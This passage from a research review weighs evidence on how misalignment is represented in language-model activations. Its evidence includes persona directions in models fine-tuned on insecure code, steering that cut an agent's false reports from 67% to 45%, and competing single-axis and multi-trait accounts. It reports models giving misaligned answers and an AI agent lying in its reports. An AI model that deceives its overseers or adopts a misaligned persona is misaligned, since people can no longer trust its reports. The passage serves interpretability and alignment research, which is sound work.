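Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code models illustrate how a direction can cause misalignment even when a particular model doesn't rely on it. They measured how the training loss changed when they pushed the activations toward the misaligned persona. Before training, a push reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the model had learned to write insecure code without relying on the persona. Yet adding a persona direction to a related model produced misaligned answers 3.55% of the time, compared with 0.90% for a random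 direction.

To show that a model relies on a direction, researchers also need to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, ablation may disturb something else, as the Olmo experiment suggests. Joad and colleagues describe their steering and ablation experiments as tests of whether the directions are relevant, not as proof that refusal depends on them.

A failed reversal is just as hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have reversed the wrong direction. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), steering along the directions that best predicted whether an AI agent would lie did not reduce lying. Steering along an honesty direction at the same layer reduced the share of false reports from 67% to 45%, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicted lies. An experimenter who had tried only the lie-predicting directions might have concluded that honesty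 couldn't be steered.

The steering strength or layer may also be wrong. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a pilot in which steering along a dishonesty direction had negligible or inconsistent effects, so the researchers recalibrated the strength. Vetter and colleagues found that all their misalignment-inducing latents were in the middle layers they analysed most closely, and that steering at other layers had much weaker effects. They acknowledge they may have missed relevant latents in those other layers.

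Sometimes a model represents a trait but can't express it. In the Qwen base model, Drake and Eberstadt could distinguish misaligned from aligned responses along the persona direction, which correctly ordered a random pair of one misaligned and one aligned response about 89% of the time. Yet steering the base model along that direction mostly made its text incoherent. Elsewhere in the study, they obtained misaligned answers from a base model after recalibrating the steering strength, so the first failure may have been partly due to the strength used. Regardless, the failure didn't mean that the direction was missing. Similarly, an aligned model could represent a good trait that it doesn't show when steered.

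### Which accounts can be true together

The edge account is compatible with any of the others, because a model could have one axis or many and still lose coherence outside its usual range. The separate-features and several-traits accounts are also compatible with each other, because the first describes how malice turns on and off and the second describes how ordinary good behaviour varies. The single-axis account is a special case of several traits in which all the directions coincide, and it may be a reasonable approximation for small pushes. It is incompatible with separate features, because on a single axis adding protection and subtracting malice are the same operation.

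Ceiling effects aren't evidence for any one account. But the single-axis account works only if they explain every missing gain, and they can't explain why the misaligned Llama became more honest than the original.

The cases best fit a combination of the other three accounts. Bad personas are mostly inactive in a normal assistant, so subtracting one does little. Honesty, generosity and independence from the user's opinion start at different levels, so steering can improve those with room to improve. Strong enough steering damages the text, whichever trait it targets.

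The evidence in this combination is strongest for several traits, because honesty and general alignment did not change together within one model. The evidence for purely protective features is weaker. It comes mainly from GPT-4o, where the low starting rate makes small effects hard to see. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found suppressed latents in Llama that did cause misalignment when subtracted. The edge account has good support on the Assistant Axis but little elsewhere.

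A better test would start with an ordinary model that has room to improve on several traits, such as honesty under pressure, sycophancy and generosity. The experimenter would steer it in small steps toward and away from a misalignment direction, and measure every trait and the quality of the text at each step. If alignment is a single axis, the traits should all improve as the model is steered away and all decline as it is steered toward. Under the separate-features account, steering away should do almost nothing at any strength, while under the edge account it should soon degrade the text. If the traits have their own directions, some should improve while others stay the same or get worse.
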